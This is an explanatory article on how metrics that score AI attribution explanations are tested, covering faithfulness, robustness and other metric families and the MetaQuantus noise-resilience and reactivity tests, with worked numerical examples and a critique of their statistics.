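# Testing the metrics that score AI explanations: noise resilience, reactivity and random reference explanations

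## Explanation metrics and why they need testing

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of machine learning that tries to show why a model produced a particular output. It mainly studies neural networks, whose decisions depend on thousands or millions of learned numbers, called weights, that no one can read as reasons. Its most prominent tools are attribution methods, which give each input feature, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a sentence, a score for its importance to one output of the model. Researchers call the full set of scores an explanation or, for an image, an attribution map, and they usually display it as a heatmap.

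Two attribution methods often produce different maps for the same image and network. Researchers have devised metrics to choose between methods, which are functions that take an explanation, an input and a model, and return one quality score. These metrics often disagree as well. Meta-evaluation tests the metrics themselves to try to find out which ones can be trusted.

### How an attribution method works

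Occlusion is one of the simplest attribution methods. It slides a blank patch across the image and records how far the model's certainty in its chosen class falls at each position. Each pixel's score is the average fall over all the patches that covered it. For example, a network might have a certainty of 0.90 that a satellite photograph shows agricultural land. If a patch over one field lowers the certainty to 0.60, it contributes a fall of 0.30 to the average of each pixel under it. A patch over a road that leaves the certainty at 0.90 contributes zero, so the finished map is bright over the fields and dark over the road.

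In a real network, covering relevant pixels can raise the network's certainty. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, covered part of the farmland in a photograph with a black rectangle, and the network's certainty that it showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the picture blacked out, it was still 0.38. The pixels beneath the rectangle therefore receive a score of −0.09, as though they were evidence against farmland. The researchers attribute this partly to black rectangles producing images unlike anything in the training data, where a network's output is unreliable. The farmland outside the rectangle was also enough to support the prediction.

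Other attribution methods work without covering any part of the image. Gradient takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these derivatives along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. GradCAM uses the activations of a late layer of the network to produce a coarse map of regions.

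We cannot tell from the map alone whether the −0.09 is a flaw of Occlusion or an accurate picture of an odd network. A classifier is easier to check because the photographs in a test set carry labels, so one can count the errors. An explanation has no such label. The label would have to state which pixels the network relied on, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes the resulting ambiguity. A heatmap over an unexpected region can mean that the attribution method failed or that the network learned the wrong thing. A sensible-looking heatmap can also arise when both are faulty.

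Researchers who build their own data only partly solve this problem. They can paste a handwritten digit onto a random background, so that the digit alone determines the label, and then treat the digit's pixels as the correct explanation. The network should use those pixels, but it may have learned to use something else. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, conclude that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield true explanation labels.

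### Ten metrics in five families

With no right answer to compare against, researchers measure properties that a good explanation should have. A metric is a function Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ) = q, where Φ is the attribution method, x the input, f the model, ŷ the class it predicts and q the score. Most metrics also have settings, such as the value that replaces a removed pixel. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics, which they sorted into 41 groups. They report no consensus on which to use. Hedström and colleagues work with ten metrics, two from each of five families. They exclude a sixth family, which checks axioms (for instance, that the attributions add up to the model's output), because its empirical results are ambiguous.

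Faithfulness metrics measure whether the features with high attributions are the ones that drive the model's output. Faithfulness Correlation repeatedly replaces a random subset of pixels with a stand-in value (the baseline) and records the sum of the subset's attributions and the drop in the model's score. The metric is the correlation between these two numbers, and higher is better. Pixel-Flipping replaces pixels in order, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and computes the area under the curve of the model's score. Lower is better, because the score should drop early if the pixels replaced first matter to the model.

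Robustness metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. Max-Sensitivity and Local Lipschitz Estimate both take the worst case over a sample of small input changes, and lower scores are better. Max-Sensitivity divides the change in the explanation by the size of the input, while Local Lipschitz Estimate divides it by the size of the input change, so their worst cases can come from different input changes. For example, if the input has size 10, an input change of 0.1 moves the explanation by 0.2, and one of 0.3 moves it by 0.3, then Max-Sensitivity is 0.03, from the larger change, and Local Lipschitz Estimate is 2, from the smaller.

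Localisation metrics compare the attribution map with a mask that marks where the object is. The Pointing-Game returns 1 if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. Relevance Mass Accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Higher scores are better on both. If the top pixel lies on the object but 70% of the attribution lies elsewhere, the Pointing-Game gives 1 and Relevance Mass Accuracy gives 0.3. However, the mask marks the object, which may not be what the network used. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, an accurate explanation will score badly on both metrics.

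Randomisation metrics test whether an explanation depends on what it should, such as the network's learned weights or the class being explained. The Model Parameter Randomisation Test replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and averages the correlation between the new explanations and the originals. A low score is better, because an explanation that barely changes when the weights are randomised cannot owe much to what the network learned. Random Logit is the correlation between the explanation for the predicted class and the explanation for another class (a logit is the raw score that a network gives a class). A low score is better here as well, because the reasons for "cat" should differ from the reasons for "truck".

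Complexity metrics measure how concentrated an explanation is, on the view that people can use a short list of reasons better than a long one. Sparseness is the Gini index of the attributions, a measure of inequality, so higher is better. The metric called Complexity is the entropy of the attributions, and lower is better. On an image of four pixels, a map that spreads importance evenly has a Gini index of 0 and an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. A map that puts all the importance on one pixel has a Gini index of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.

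A concentrated explanation can be misleading, as Klotz and colleagues show with a satellite image that is nearly all forest. The Occlusion map covered the forest evenly and had a Sparseness score of 0.08. The map from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backward through the network, marked one small patch and scored 0.47. They judge the second map to be the misleading one, despite its higher score.

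### Conflicting rankings

The ten scores are hard to compare directly. Higher is better for four of them and lower is better for six, and a correlation of 0.4 is not on the same scale as an area under a curve. Comparing ranks instead of raw scores avoids this problem but reveals a worse one, that metrics can rank the same explanations differently. In their opening example, Hedström and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, explained its prediction with Gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM, and scored the three explanations with two faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping. Gradient ranked first under one metric and last under the other, so someone using only one of them would have adopted or discarded Gradient depending on which they picked.

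A toy model shows how this can happen when both calculations are correct. The model adds up three features with weights 10, 9 and 1. Each feature equals 1, and the baseline is 0. The output is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 10, 9 and 1. Explanation A assigns them 10, 1 and 0, and explanation B assigns them 9, 10 and 1.

| | Faithfulness Correlation (high is good) | Pixel-Flipping (low is good) |
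|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 1, 0 | 0.66 | 7.00 |
| B: 9, 10, 1 | 0.98 | 7.33 |

The correlation, taken here over subsets of one feature, depends on the sizes of the attributions, and B scores better on it because its sizes are nearly right. Pixel-Flipping depends only on the order of the attributions, and A scores better on it because its order is right, while B swaps the top two. A reader could reasonably prefer either explanation, depending on whether they care about sizes or order.

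Settings can reverse a ranking even within one metric. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used Deletion, a close relative of Pixel-Flipping, to score more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier with over 2,000 images. The order of the methods changed with the baseline, which determines how pixels are altered. They proved that this also happens in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, whereas adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's value. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and two other methods therefore get the best possible scores under the zero baseline, while Saliency and SmoothGrad, which use only the gradient, get them under the noise baseline.

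Klotz and colleagues found a similar disagreement among robustness metrics when they compared five attribution methods on three collections of satellite images. On all three, DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an input and a reference input back through the network, ranked last on Average Sensitivity (Max-Sensitivity with a mean in place of the maximum) and first on Local Lipschitz Estimate.

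The problem persists in newer work. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. GradCAM-type methods had the best localisation scores on most of the networks when the mask was a rectangle around the object. Tests with masks that followed the object pixel by pixel showed that much of this lead came from scores reaching the upper limit of the rectangle metric.

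*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three common faithfulness criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One of the three, sufficiency, is the drop in the model's score when only the features named by the explanation remain, so a small drop is good. Another, comprehensiveness, is the drop when those features are removed, so a large drop is good. If a network can recognise a bird from either its beak or its wing alone, an explanation that names only the beak is perfect on sufficiency but gets zero on comprehensiveness, because the network can still recognise the bird from its wing when the beak is removed.

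Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, since an attribution map does not specify what it claims about the model. Two metrics can therefore disagree because they check different claims, even if both work correctly. The choice between them has to depend on how the explanation will be used, for example to meet a lender's legal duty to state its principal reasons for refusing a loan. Showing that a metric is consistent does not settle that choice. The baseline problem fits this account less neatly, because Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of reference value may be part of the claim in one setting and a source of measurement error in another.

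In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 metrics to 13 attribution methods for models that read scanned documents, and found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness and complexity metrics. They judged two others, Infidelity and Monotonicity, unreliable. The agreement is weaker evidence that the metrics are sound than it looks, however, because many faithfulness metrics replace features with a baseline and may share any distortion this introduces.

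### Checks on new metrics before 2023

According to Hedström and colleagues, researchers who proposed new metrics in the early 2020s usually supported them with one kind of check. Rieger and Hansen (2020) used a randomisation experiment, in which a random explanation should score differently from a real one. Arias-Duart and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to a network with random weights. Rong and colleagues (2022) tested ranking consistency, meaning whether a metric keeps attribution methods in the same order when the evaluation procedure varies. Tomsett and colleagues had gone further in 2020, borrowing reliability tests from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they showed that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another.

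Neither kind of check is enough alone. A metric may separate real maps from random ones and still rank the real ones differently when the baseline changes. A ranking may also be steady for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues found this with Insertion, which reverses Deletion by starting from an image consisting only of the baseline and restoring the most important pixels first. Its ranking of methods held fairly steady across 11 baselines, but 80% of the score came from images very unlike any the network had seen in training. MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines tests of steadiness and responsiveness in one procedure.

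## What can be tested without knowing the right explanation

MetaQuantus depends on an argument about which parts of an evaluation a researcher can check. Hedström and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Nobody knows the right explanation of a neural network's decision.
2. A metric takes an explanation as its input, so nobody can check its scores either.
3. Researchers can check the input to the network and the prediction that comes out.
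4. They can therefore change the input or the network, leave the attribution method and the metric alone, and see how the scores move.

This procedure can expose a metric that behaves erratically or never responds to anything, but it does not show whether a well-behaved metric also measures the quality of explanations.

### Why nobody can check the scores

Some very simple models have a known right explanation. In the earlier toy linear model, with weights of 10, 9 and 1, each feature contributes its weight times its value, so we can work out the true explanation by hand. Hedström and colleagues mention shallow decision trees as another example. They say that a neural network generally has no true explanation to compare an attribution map with, because its inner workings are unknown.

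*Statistics and explainability* (2024) gives the more basic reason that the field has no clear and usable definition of an explanation, and without one no answer counts as correct. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* also treats the missing definition as one of four linked problems, along with deciding what properties explanations should have, how to evaluate them and how to use them.

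Further research may uncover the right explanation if networks are merely hard to understand, but if the definition of a right explanation is missing, someone must choose one first. The argument for MetaQuantus works in both cases, since it assumes only that the true explanation is unavailable. Datasets with planted explanations only partly solve this problem, since the network may not use the planted feature.

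The trouble then spreads from explanations to metrics. An evaluation is a chain of three calculations, each of which uses the result of the one before:

model f → explanation Φ(x, f, ŷ) → score Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ)

Any uncertainty about the explanation carries over to the score. Hedström and colleagues call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. If a faithfulness metric gives a heatmap a low score, the heatmap or the metric may be poor, and we have no third measurement to determine which.

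Anyone can check a metric's arithmetic, for example that an attribution map has a Gini index of 0.47. But without knowing the right explanation, nobody can check whether this makes the map a better explanation than one with an index of 0.08.

### Changing only the checkable parts

Researchers know every pixel value of the input and can see which class the network predicts before and after they change something. They can therefore call a perturbation minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. They still do not know how the network arrived at either prediction.

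This sorting works best for classifiers. A model that predicts a number, such as a house price, gives a slightly different number after almost any change, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as disruptive. Hedström and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

They then add noise to the input or to the network's weights, recompute the explanation and score it again. The attribution method, the metric and all their settings stay the same.

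As an example, suppose the linear model above answers "yes" when its output exceeds 10. The attribution method is Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. In a linear model, this gives the true contributions. The metrics are Sparseness and Faithfulness Correlation, the latter computed by replacing one feature at a time with a baseline of 0.

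| Features | Output | Answer | Explanation | Sparseness | Faithfulness Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 20 | yes | 10, 9, 1 | 0.300 | 1.00 |
| 1.01, 0.99, 1 | 20.01 | yes | 10.1, 8.91, 1 | 0.303 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 1 | 3.8 | no | 1, 1.8, 1 | 0.140 | 1.00 |

Sparseness hardly changes when the features change slightly, but it falls by more than half when the answer flips. We can see this without deciding whether the original score of 0.300 was right.

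Some earlier checks on metrics changed the baseline rather than the input. The resulting shifts in ranking are hard to judge, because nothing outside the metric measures how big a change of baseline is. When researchers change the input, they can use the network's prediction to measure the size of the change. Hedström and colleagues make the same point about checks that use random explanations or untrained networks. They argue that researchers can make better-grounded claims about how the scores should respond if they control the strength of a change.

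### Failure modes

The argument leads to two requirements, which Hedström and colleagues call failure modes because a bad metric may violate them. Noise resilience requires that a metric's scores and its ranking of attribution methods stay much the same after a minor perturbation. Reactivity requires that its scores get worse after a disruptive perturbation.

These tests look for failures because showing that a metric gives the right scores would require knowing those scores. However, some behaviour is wrong whatever the right scores are. If a thermometer shows 20 degrees in both a freezer and an oven, we can conclude that it is broken without knowing either temperature. We can conclude the same if it jumps between 5 and 35 degrees while lying on a table in a still room.

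Hedström and colleagues compare this to engineers probing software for weaknesses before deploying it. Breaking into a system shows that it is insecure, but a failed attempt shows only that those particular attacks did not work.

Both tests, noise resilience and reactivity, are necessary because they catch opposite faults. A metric that always returns the same scores is perfectly steady but can't react to a change, while one that returns random numbers changes even when it should stay steady. Hedström and colleagues tried both of these deliberately useless metrics, and each failed at least one of the tests.

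### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results under comparable conditions, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much is reliable, because someone who weighs 70 kilos sees 72 every time. It also responds to real changes, showing 77 if they pick up a five-kilo bag. Only an object of known weight would reveal the error, and explanation metrics have no equivalent, because the right explanation isn't known.

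The scale adds the same two kilos to everyone, so it still shows which of two people is heavier. A constant error in a metric would also matter little when we use the metric to rank attribution methods, which is its main use. A height gauge mislabelled as a scale would be worse. It would give steady readings and often rank people correctly, since taller people tend to be heavier, but it would wrongly rank a tall, thin person above a shorter, heavier one. A metric that measures something merely related to explanation quality has this kind of fault.

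*SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, separates three aspects of reliability: whether results stay the same over time, whether different versions of an evaluation agree, and whether its parts measure the same concept. It adds that a reliable measure may not be valid. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) calculates the reliability of explanation measures. It assesses test-retest reliability by computing the same measure twice for each item and correlating the two sets of results. It also examines how much the results vary between subsets of the data and how well raters agree.

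Repeating the same measurement would reveal little about many of the metrics that MetaQuantus covers. Sparseness, for example, is a fixed formula, so it always gives the same map the same score. Changing the conditions slightly makes the test harder to pass.

Reactivity is harder to classify as reliability than noise resilience is. Hedström and colleagues define reliability as giving similar results under consistent conditions, and a thermometer stuck at one reading meets that definition. The reactivity test requires scores to change when the prediction does, which is closer to a test of validity. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which generates metrics that approximate human judgements, uses a similar pair of measures, Sensitivity and Stability. It counts both as evidence of construct validity, meaning that a metric captures an abstract concept such as quality.

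The more cautious label suits MetaQuantus, however. *AutoMetrics* rephrases texts and replaces words with synonyms, among other changes designed to preserve the quality being evaluated. Hedström and colleagues know that their minor perturbations preserve the prediction, but nobody knows how these affect the quality of the explanation.

Hedström and colleagues also say that nobody can determine a metric's validity without true explanations. This is correct for what *AutoMetrics* calls criterion validity, which is agreement with a reference standard such as human labels. But researchers can gather indirect evidence of validity without true explanations. They can prove mathematically what a metric rewards, as Picard and colleagues did for Deletion in linear models, or check whether metrics that should measure the same property agree, as Hedström and colleagues do in one of their own experiments.

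### What a failed test shows

A good metric can fail a noise resilience test because the attribution method is unstable. Researchers hold the method fixed, but the map it produces can still change. If slight noise in the image leads the method to produce a very different map, a good metric may well give that map a different score.

The features a network relies on can also change while its prediction stays the same. For example, the network that can recognise a bird from either its beak or its wing might switch from the beak to the wing after a small change to its weights, and still predict "bird". If the attribution method kept marking the beak, its explanation would now be worse, and a metric that correctly gave it a lower score would be rated as less resilient to noise.

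To test how much their results depend on the attribution methods, Hedström and colleagues recomputed the metrics' overall results with different sets of two, three or four methods. The choice of set made little difference. This supports the comparison between metrics, although Gradient was in almost every set, so the sets were less varied than they could have been. All the metrics also score the same perturbed maps, so if one metric's scores vary far more than the rest, the maps cannot be the only cause. The comparison still favours metrics that miss real changes in the maps.

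The reactivity test has a different problem. A perfect metric can fail it when the attribution method still works after the disruption. In the table above, Faithfulness Correlation correctly gives 1.00 in all three rows, because the explanation is exactly correct each time. But it would fail the test because its score did not get worse when the answer flipped.

Hedström and colleagues expect scores to fall under disruption because they assume that an ideal metric's original score is already close to the best the attribution method can achieve. They also say that disrupted inputs usually produce scattered attributions. This may often be true in a real network, but they acknowledge that their assumption will not always hold, and they do not expect even good metrics to give worse scores every time. They add that nobody can verify how attribution methods behave under disruption, so the test relies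 on an expectation that cannot be checked.

A test can also be badly designed. The Model Parameter Randomisation Test has led researchers to reject some attribution methods, but several groups later found confounding factors in it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) lists the order in which the test randomises the layers, the way researchers preprocess the explanations, and the choice of model and task. MetaQuantus applies similar reasoning to metrics, so its results may also depend on choices such as the type and amount of noise. If a metric fails, researchers have good reason to distrust it in that setting and look for the cause, but the failure doesn't prove that the metric is faulty.

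### What a passed test shows

A pass is even weaker evidence. A metric that ignored the explanation and returned the network's certainty in its original prediction would do well on both tests, because slight noise barely changes that certainty and a disruption that makes the network choose another class normally lowers it. Yet this metric would give every attribution method the same score, so it could not tell a good explanation from a bad one.

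Hedström and colleagues claim that at least one of their tests will detect a metric whose scores don't depend on the model, the data or the explanation. This example passes because its scores do depend on the model and the data. The tests change only those two things, so a metric can pass by responding to them directly.

The researchers caution that a metric that passes the tests may still not be valid, because its reliability "does not necessarily imply any intrinsic validity". They advise judging even that reliability only in relation to the specific experiment, and they acknowledge a risk that people will misuse the tests once they are easily available. Their experiments cover only image classifiers. They plan to extend the tests to text, tables and time series, which will first require metrics that can handle such data.

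## Noise resilience: staying steady when little has changed

Hedström and colleagues test noise resilience by adding slight noise to either the images or the network's weights. Each test produces two numbers between 0 and 1. Intra-consistency (IAC) measures whether the scores have shifted, and inter-consistency (IEC) measures how many attribution methods keep their rank.

### Which perturbations count as minor

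The formal definition compares the network's prediction ŷ before a change with its prediction y′ after it. The perturbation is minor if

‖ŷ − y′‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold much smaller than 1 and ‖·‖ₚ is a measure of distance. For classifiers, Hedström and colleagues use p = 1, which makes the distance the absolute difference between two class labels. If we number the classes 0, 1, 2 and so on, the difference is 0 when the class stays the same and at least 1 when it changes. The condition therefore amounts to an unchanged label. Some networks can give one image several labels at once. For these, ŷ and y′ are lists of zeros and ones with an entry for each possible label, and every entry has to stay the same.

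A minor perturbation can change the input, the weights or both. The experiments change one at a time, and the researchers leave changing both at once to future work, along with adding noise to the network's inner layers.

The definition doesn't limit the size of the change. A perturbation could remove most of an image's content and lower the network's certainty from 0.99 to 0.51, and it would still count as minor if the label stayed the same. In practice, the noise settings keep the changes small.

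### The input test and the model test

The Input Perturbation Test has four steps:

1. Explain N test images with each of L attribution methods, and score every explanation with the metric.
2. Add a separate random number to every pixel, drawn uniformly from a narrow range such as −0.001 to 0.001. The predicted class has to stay the same.
3. Recompute the explanations with the same attribution methods and score them with the same metric.
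4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times with fresh noise.

Pixel values often run from 0 to 1. On that scale, neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. Noise of at most 0.001 is therefore no more than about a quarter of the smallest step the image file can record. Nobody could see it, and even slight camera noise would be larger.

In step 2, the Model Perturbation Test changes the network and leaves the images alone. It multiplies each weight by a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and spread 0.001. A weight of 2 might become 2.002, and a weight of −0.5 might become −0.4995. Multiplication keeps the noise proportional to each weight, so larger weights tend to change more and a weight of zero stays at zero. Hedström and colleagues took this procedure from Bykov and colleagues (2022), who used noisy weights to improve explanations.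 Their notation doesn't specify whether 0.001 is the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and a weight of 2 would typically change by about 0.06.

The right amount and type of noise depend on the data, so users of the tests have to choose them. For images, Hedström and colleagues also keep the limits of the noise within the range of pixel values in the test set.

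Their main benchmark uses K = 5 and repeats the procedure three times. It covers 1,024 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), 384 digits pasted onto photographs, and 206 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They use six attribution methods on the first three collections and three on ImageNet. One run of one test on MNIST therefore produces 36,864 scores per metric, made up of 1,024 × 6 original scores and five times as many perturbed ones. According to the PyPI page for *MetaQuantus*, the researchers' installable software, the results vary slightly with the random seed, but the overall trends should hold.

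Some of this variation comes from the metrics themselves. In the benchmark, Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping both replace pixels with random values, and Faithfulness Correlation also picks its subsets of pixels at random. Either metric can therefore give the same map two different scores even if the image and network are unchanged. Running the tests once with the noise set to zero would measure this randomness, so we could separate it from the response to the perturbation.

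### Intra-consistency: comparing the scores

IAC compares the scores of the same images before and after the noise:

IAC = (1/K) Σₖ d(q̂, q′ₖ)

Here q̂ is the list of N original scores, q′ₖ is the list of N scores after the k-th perturbation, and d is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the two lists. IAC is the average of the K p-values, and a higher IAC is better for noise resilience.

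The Wilcoxon test ranks the N differences between the paired scores by absolute size, then separately adds up the ranks of the rises and the ranks of the falls. If the noise pushes scores up as often and as far as it pushes them down, the two sums should be similar. According to the documentation of the Python library SciPy, the null hypothesis is that the distribution of the differences is symmetric about zero. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true.

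Suppose that noise changes a metric's scores on five images by +0.01, −0.02, +0.03, +0.04 and +0.05. The only fall is the second smallest change, so the ranks of the falls sum to 2 and those of the rises to 13. If each sign were decided by a coin toss, all 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. In three of them, the ranks of the falls sum to 2 or less: no falls, a fall only at rank 1, and a fall only at rank 2. In another three, the ranks of the rises sum to 2 or less. The p-value is therefore 6/32, or about 0.19.

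Hedström and colleagues chose the Wilcoxon test because metrics use different scales and their raw values often mean little. The test does not assume any particular distribution of scores. It also depends only on the signs of the differences and their ranking by size, so if all five changes were 1,000 times larger, the p-value would still be 0.19.

### Inter-consistency: comparing the rankings

IEC checks whether the metric still places the attribution methods in the same order:

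IEC = (1/(N × L)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ

Uᵢⱼ is 1 if method j has the same rank on image i before and after the noise, and 0 otherwise. The rank after the noise is based on the method's average score over the K perturbations.

To illustrate the ranking step, Hedström and colleagues use one image and three methods with scores of 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66, which give ranks 2, 1 and 3. Suppose the noise changes the scores to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.66:

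| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Rank before | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score after | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Rank after | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Same rank? | no | no | yes |

Only the third method keeps its rank, so IEC for this image is 1/3. The full score is the average over all the images.

IEC counts only exact rank matches, so it is a rough measure of how much an order has changed. Suppose a metric ranks six methods, and noise moves the last one to first place. The other five each drop one place, so no method keeps its rank and IEC is 0. If the first and last methods swap places instead, the middle four keep their ranks and IEC is 0.67. But the first change reverses the order of only 5 of the 15 possible pairs, while the second reverses 9.

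The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the IEC either. Two methods with scores of 0.7600 and 0.7601 can swap places after a negligible change, and this lowers the IEC as much as a swap between methods whose scores were far apart. A metric that correctly gives two similar methods nearly equal scores will therefore tend to have a lower IEC than one that separates them widely. The IEC also depends on the number of methods, because a random reordering would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average with three methods and a sixth with six.

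### What the p-value detects

Two invented metrics show what IAC can and cannot detect. Both score 1,024 images on a scale from 0 to 1. After slight noise, each of the first metric's scores moves by a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5, while the second metric's scores all rise by exactly 0.001.

IAC ranks the jumpy metric above the drifting one, although most people would call the jumpy one useless and the drifting one extremely steady. The jumpy metric's rises and falls balance, so the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The drifting metric's differences all have the same sign. Under the null hypothesis, that is as unlikely as 1,024 coin tosses all landing the same way. The probability is 2/2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10⁻³⁰⁸), so the drifting metric's IAC is practically 0.

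IAC therefore detects a systematic shift in one direction, and the size of the noise does not affect it. If the jumpy metric's scores moved by at most 0.0001 instead of 0.5, its expected IAC would still be 0.5.

IEC partly makes up for this. If two attribution methods have scores 0.1 apart, the jumpy metric reverses their order in about 40% of single perturbations. The drifting metric never does, because it raises every score by the same amount. However, averaging over the K perturbations before ranking hides some of the jumpiness, and a larger K hides more of it. With K = 5 the order flips for about 29% of images, and with K = 100 it would flip for less than 1%.

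Using a p-value also makes IAC hard to interpret as a grade. Hedström and colleagues treat 1 as the ideal value, but a metric whose scores move at random in both directions has an expected IAC of only 0.5. For such a metric, the average of five independent p-values has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a single run could easily give 0.4 for one metric of this kind and 0.6 for another.

A metric's IAC is close to 1 mainly when its scores do not change at all. The Pointing-Game, which can only return 0 or 1, has an IAC of 0.977 in the input test on MNIST, probably because noise this small rarely moves the highest attribution across the edge of the mask. When every difference is zero, SciPy's Wilcoxon test gives no p-value for large samples by default, because it drops the zeros. Another setting splits the ranks of the zeros evenly between rises and falls, which gives a p-value of 1.

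Rounding can also matter when the scores barely change, because the test ranks differences however small they are. In a SciPy documentation example with four pairs of numbers, three of the differences should all have a size of 0.05, but rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ make them slightly unequal and change the p-value from 0.5 to 0.5625.

The number of images matters more. Suppose noise changes a metric's scores at random, following a normal distribution, and also shifts them all by a tenth of that distribution's standard deviation. The expected p-value is about 0.43 with 50 images, 0.27 with 206 and 0.03 with 1,024. The metric is equally steady in all three cases, but a larger sample makes the slight shift easier to detect. This makes it risky to compare IAC scores between MNIST, with 1,024 images, and ImageNet, with 206.

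The model test may also break an assumption of the Wilcoxon test, which requires the differences to be independent of one another, according to the SciPy documentation. If one noisy copy of the network produces the predictions for all the images, the same noise affects all their scores, which may then move in the same direction. The p-value could then be near 0 in every repetition, even if the direction changed from one repetition to the next. It is unclear how much this affected the benchmark. Sparseness has an IAC of 0.929 in the model test on MNIST, which is far too high for its scores to have all moved together.

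A high p-value is generally questionable evidence of similarity, because a test can fail to find a clear shift either when there is none or when the data are too noisy to reveal one. Statisticians who want to show that two sets of measurements agree usually run an equivalence test, for which they must decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate. That would be difficult here because the scores have no common scale. One option would be to set the tolerance as a fraction of the typical gap between attribution methods, so that a shift would count only if it were large enough to affect the ranking.

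### The entropy metric on MNIST

The entropy metric, which Hedström and colleagues call Complexity, behaves much like the drifting metric. In the input test on MNIST, its IAC is 0.009, close to the lowest possible value, and its IEC is 1.000. The noise therefore shifted its scores systematically, but the six attribution methods kept their ranks on almost every image.

The noise most likely moved nearly all the scores slightly in one direction, though Hedström and colleagues do not report the sizes of the shifts. A large shift that affected all six methods equally would produce the same two numbers, but noise of 0.001 seems unlikely to cause one.

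One possible cause is the way entropy is calculated. Much of an MNIST image is blank background. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion give a blank pixel an attribution of exactly zero if their reference value is also blank, since replacing blank with blank changes nothing. Noise makes these pixels slightly different from the reference, so their attributions become tiny positive or negative numbers. Entropy uses absolute values, so a change of either sign raises it. For example, a map of four pixels with attributions of 3, 1, 0 and 0 has an entropy of 0.562. If the zeros become 0.001 and −0.001, the entropy rises to 0.567. Noise would raise entropy in this way on every image with a blank background.

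This can't be the whole explanation. An average p-value of 0.009 over six methods requires very low p-values for all six, and the argument doesn't apply to Gradient or GradCAM, which can give a blank pixel a non-zero attribution.

It doesn't explain the model test either, since noise in the weights leaves the background blank. In that test the entropy metric has an IAC of 0.167 and an IEC of 1.000. The IAC was the same in all three runs and equals one sixth. Since the benchmark used six attribution methods on MNIST, the p-value may have been 0 for five and 1 for the other. That would mean one method's maps had the same entropy after the weights changed, while the maps of the other five shifted consistently.

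Such a shift matters little to someone who only wants to rank attribution methods, because it changes all the scores by about the same amount. A reader who looked only at the low IAC would reject one of the steadiest rankings in the benchmark.

### When the label stays but the reasons change

A model can keep its answer while its reasons change, as the bird network does when it switches from the beak to the wing. The noise test then penalises a metric for correctly responding to the change. Such a change can be large, as in the toy linear model with weights of 10, 9 and 1, which answers "yes" when its output exceeds 10.

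| Features | Output | Answer | True explanation | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 20 | yes | 10, 9, 1 | 0.300 |
| 1.001, 0.999, 1.001 | 20.002 | yes | 10.01, 8.991, 1.001 | 0.300 |
| 0.1, 1, 1 | 11 | yes | 1, 9, 1 | 0.485 |
| 1.9, 0, 1 | 20 | yes | 19, 0, 1 | 0.633 |

The answer is "yes" in every row, so all three changes from the first row are minor by definition. In the third row, the model has lost one of its two main reasons and relies almost entirely on the second feature. The true explanation has become more concentrated, so Sparseness correctly rises from 0.300 to 0.485. This rise is larger than the change in the earlier example, where the answer flipped to "no" and Sparseness fell to 0.140. A noise test would count the rise against the metric.

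A stricter definition could require the network's output to stay close to its original value. That would rule out the third row, where the output falls from 20 to 11, but not the fourth. There the output is still exactly 20, although the second feature no longer contributes and the first provides nearly all of the total. Different contributions can add up to the same output, so checking the output alone can't guarantee that the reasons for it have stayed the same.

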